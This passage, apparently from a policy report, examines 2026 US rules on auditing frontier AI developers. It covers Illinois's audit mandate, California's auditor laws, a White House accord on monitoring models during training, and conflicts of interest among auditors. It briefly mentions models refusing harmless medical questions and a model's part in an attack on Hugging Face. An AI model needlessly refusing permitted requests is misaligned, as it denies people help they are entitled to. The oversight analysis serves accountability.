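Illinois also copied most of SB 53 in its own law, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Unlike SB 53, it requires independent audits of frontier developers. It is the first state law to do so, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with its duties on frameworks, transparency reports and risk summaries, and examines its internal controls. Those duties include following the company's own framework, so the auditor mostly checks whether it does what it has promised.

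The company must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for this work. The law doesn't mention training records, so access to them depends on what the company has promised. If its framework commits it to keeping graders away from the chain of thought, the auditor would have a strong case for reading the reward code and the training logs, and could catch an error like Anthropic's. Without that commitment, the company can argue that the auditor doesn't need those records, which gives companies a reason to promise little about training.

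The same limit applies to the three kinds of post-training decision. An auditor might need the refusal data to confirm that a company applied the safety training described in its framework. The auditor would rarely need the scores of rejected checkpoints, because the law does not require a company to choose the checkpoint with the fewest needless refusals.

Companies may also ban note-taking and copying, and require auditors to read documents on company premises. These are reasonable precautions for valuable recipes, but they would make it hard to compare the results of, say, a hundred training runs.

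The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The report has to describe the auditor's methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed, so readers may learn whether that included any training records. State officials also receive the redacted version. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full report, although the company must keep it while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. The law exempts unredacted reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some of them. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, receives Model Reports largely unredacted.

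### California's rules for auditors

California doesn't require such an audit, but on 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on potential auditors. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI models. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, as CIO Dive reports.

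Neither duty gives outsiders access to a company's training records. Under SB 813, no developer has to hire an approved organization or undergo an audit (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The approval criteria concern an organization's ability to assess a model "in operation", which suggests tests of finished models more than reviews of how companies trained them. Each approved organization must report every year on its methods and on changes to its governance and funding, but it does not have to report what it found at a particular company.

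A developer may still want an audit because a court can treat one done under the state's standards as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm from a model. A company worried about lawsuits might therefore let an auditor see more than the law requires, if it trusts the auditor to keep the details secret. An early version of AB 1405, summarized in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, prohibited auditors from disclosing information without authorization.

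### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence extends the idea of outside audits to six companies but imposes no legal duty. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

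Each signatory to the White House's four-point AI accord agrees to monitor "the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator independently assesses whether it works, and both report to a committee of the company's board.

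Because the accord mentions training, an auditor could reasonably ask for records of what the monitors detected during a run. But the auditor could confirm that the monitors worked without learning what data the company used or how it chose a checkpoint. The accord's four commitments don't include a specific right of access or require the findings to be published. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord establishes no common auditor or testing method, so one company could allow a thorough inspection and another a brief one, and both could claim to have complied.

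Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to embed third-party evaluators in their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Embedded evaluators could learn about decisions that an annual audit would miss. They might be present when staff choose between two checkpoints, or when testers have doubts that the benchmarks don't support, as happened with GPT-4o. They would need access to internal discussions and training records to do this. If they could only query the models, they would learn little more about training than outside testers do now.

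Outsiders' work so far, including METR's tests of the model behind Mythos 5.2 and its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, is closer to testing and investigation than to an audit of training. Such work can reveal a great deal about how a model behaves, but it doesn't establish which training decisions caused that behavior.

### Publication or a confidential audit

When a developer publishes its training decisions, anyone can check them and find inconsistencies, such as the conflicting values for β in the Tülu 3 paper. Other researchers can also build on the material. But publishing it helps rivals too, and could help attackers.

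A confidential audit keeps the details from rivals and attackers, but also from researchers, customers and users, who then can't catch mistakes the auditor missed. However, an auditor can see records that even an open developer might not publish, such as the internal experiment records behind the Tülu 3 commands.

How much the public gains from an audit depends on the question the auditor has to answer. A report that a company "substantially complied" with its framework would not help someone whose harmless medical questions the model keeps refusing. A more useful question would be whether the company tested a version that refused fewer harmless requests without answering more of the dangerous ones. The auditor could answer yes or no without revealing the data mixture, but none of the US laws requires an auditor to ask this.

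Payment can also bias an assessment. Both Illinois and California allow a developer to pay the organization that assesses it, but not to make the payment depend on the result. Illinois also bars either party from having a financial interest in the other. These rules prevent the most direct pressure, but the developer still chooses whom to hire next year, which gives the auditor an incentive to be lenient. Suppose an audit earns a firm $500,000 in profit, and a critical report would cut its chance of being rehired from 90% to 60%. Writing that report would cost the firm $150,000 in expected future profit. A reputation for honesty may outweigh this incentive, particularly if customers or courts rely on the firm's reports.

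Outside evaluators can also depend on developers for free access to models. METR's Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the California State Senate's website. METR used them to run a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. A smaller evaluator without free access might not have been able to do the work, though this doesn't show that METR's findings were biased.

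A state could weaken these incentives by choosing the auditor itself and billing the developers. New York will charge large developers a share of the cost of running its new office. If it funded audits the same way, a company would still pay for its audit but could not replace an auditor who had written a critical report.
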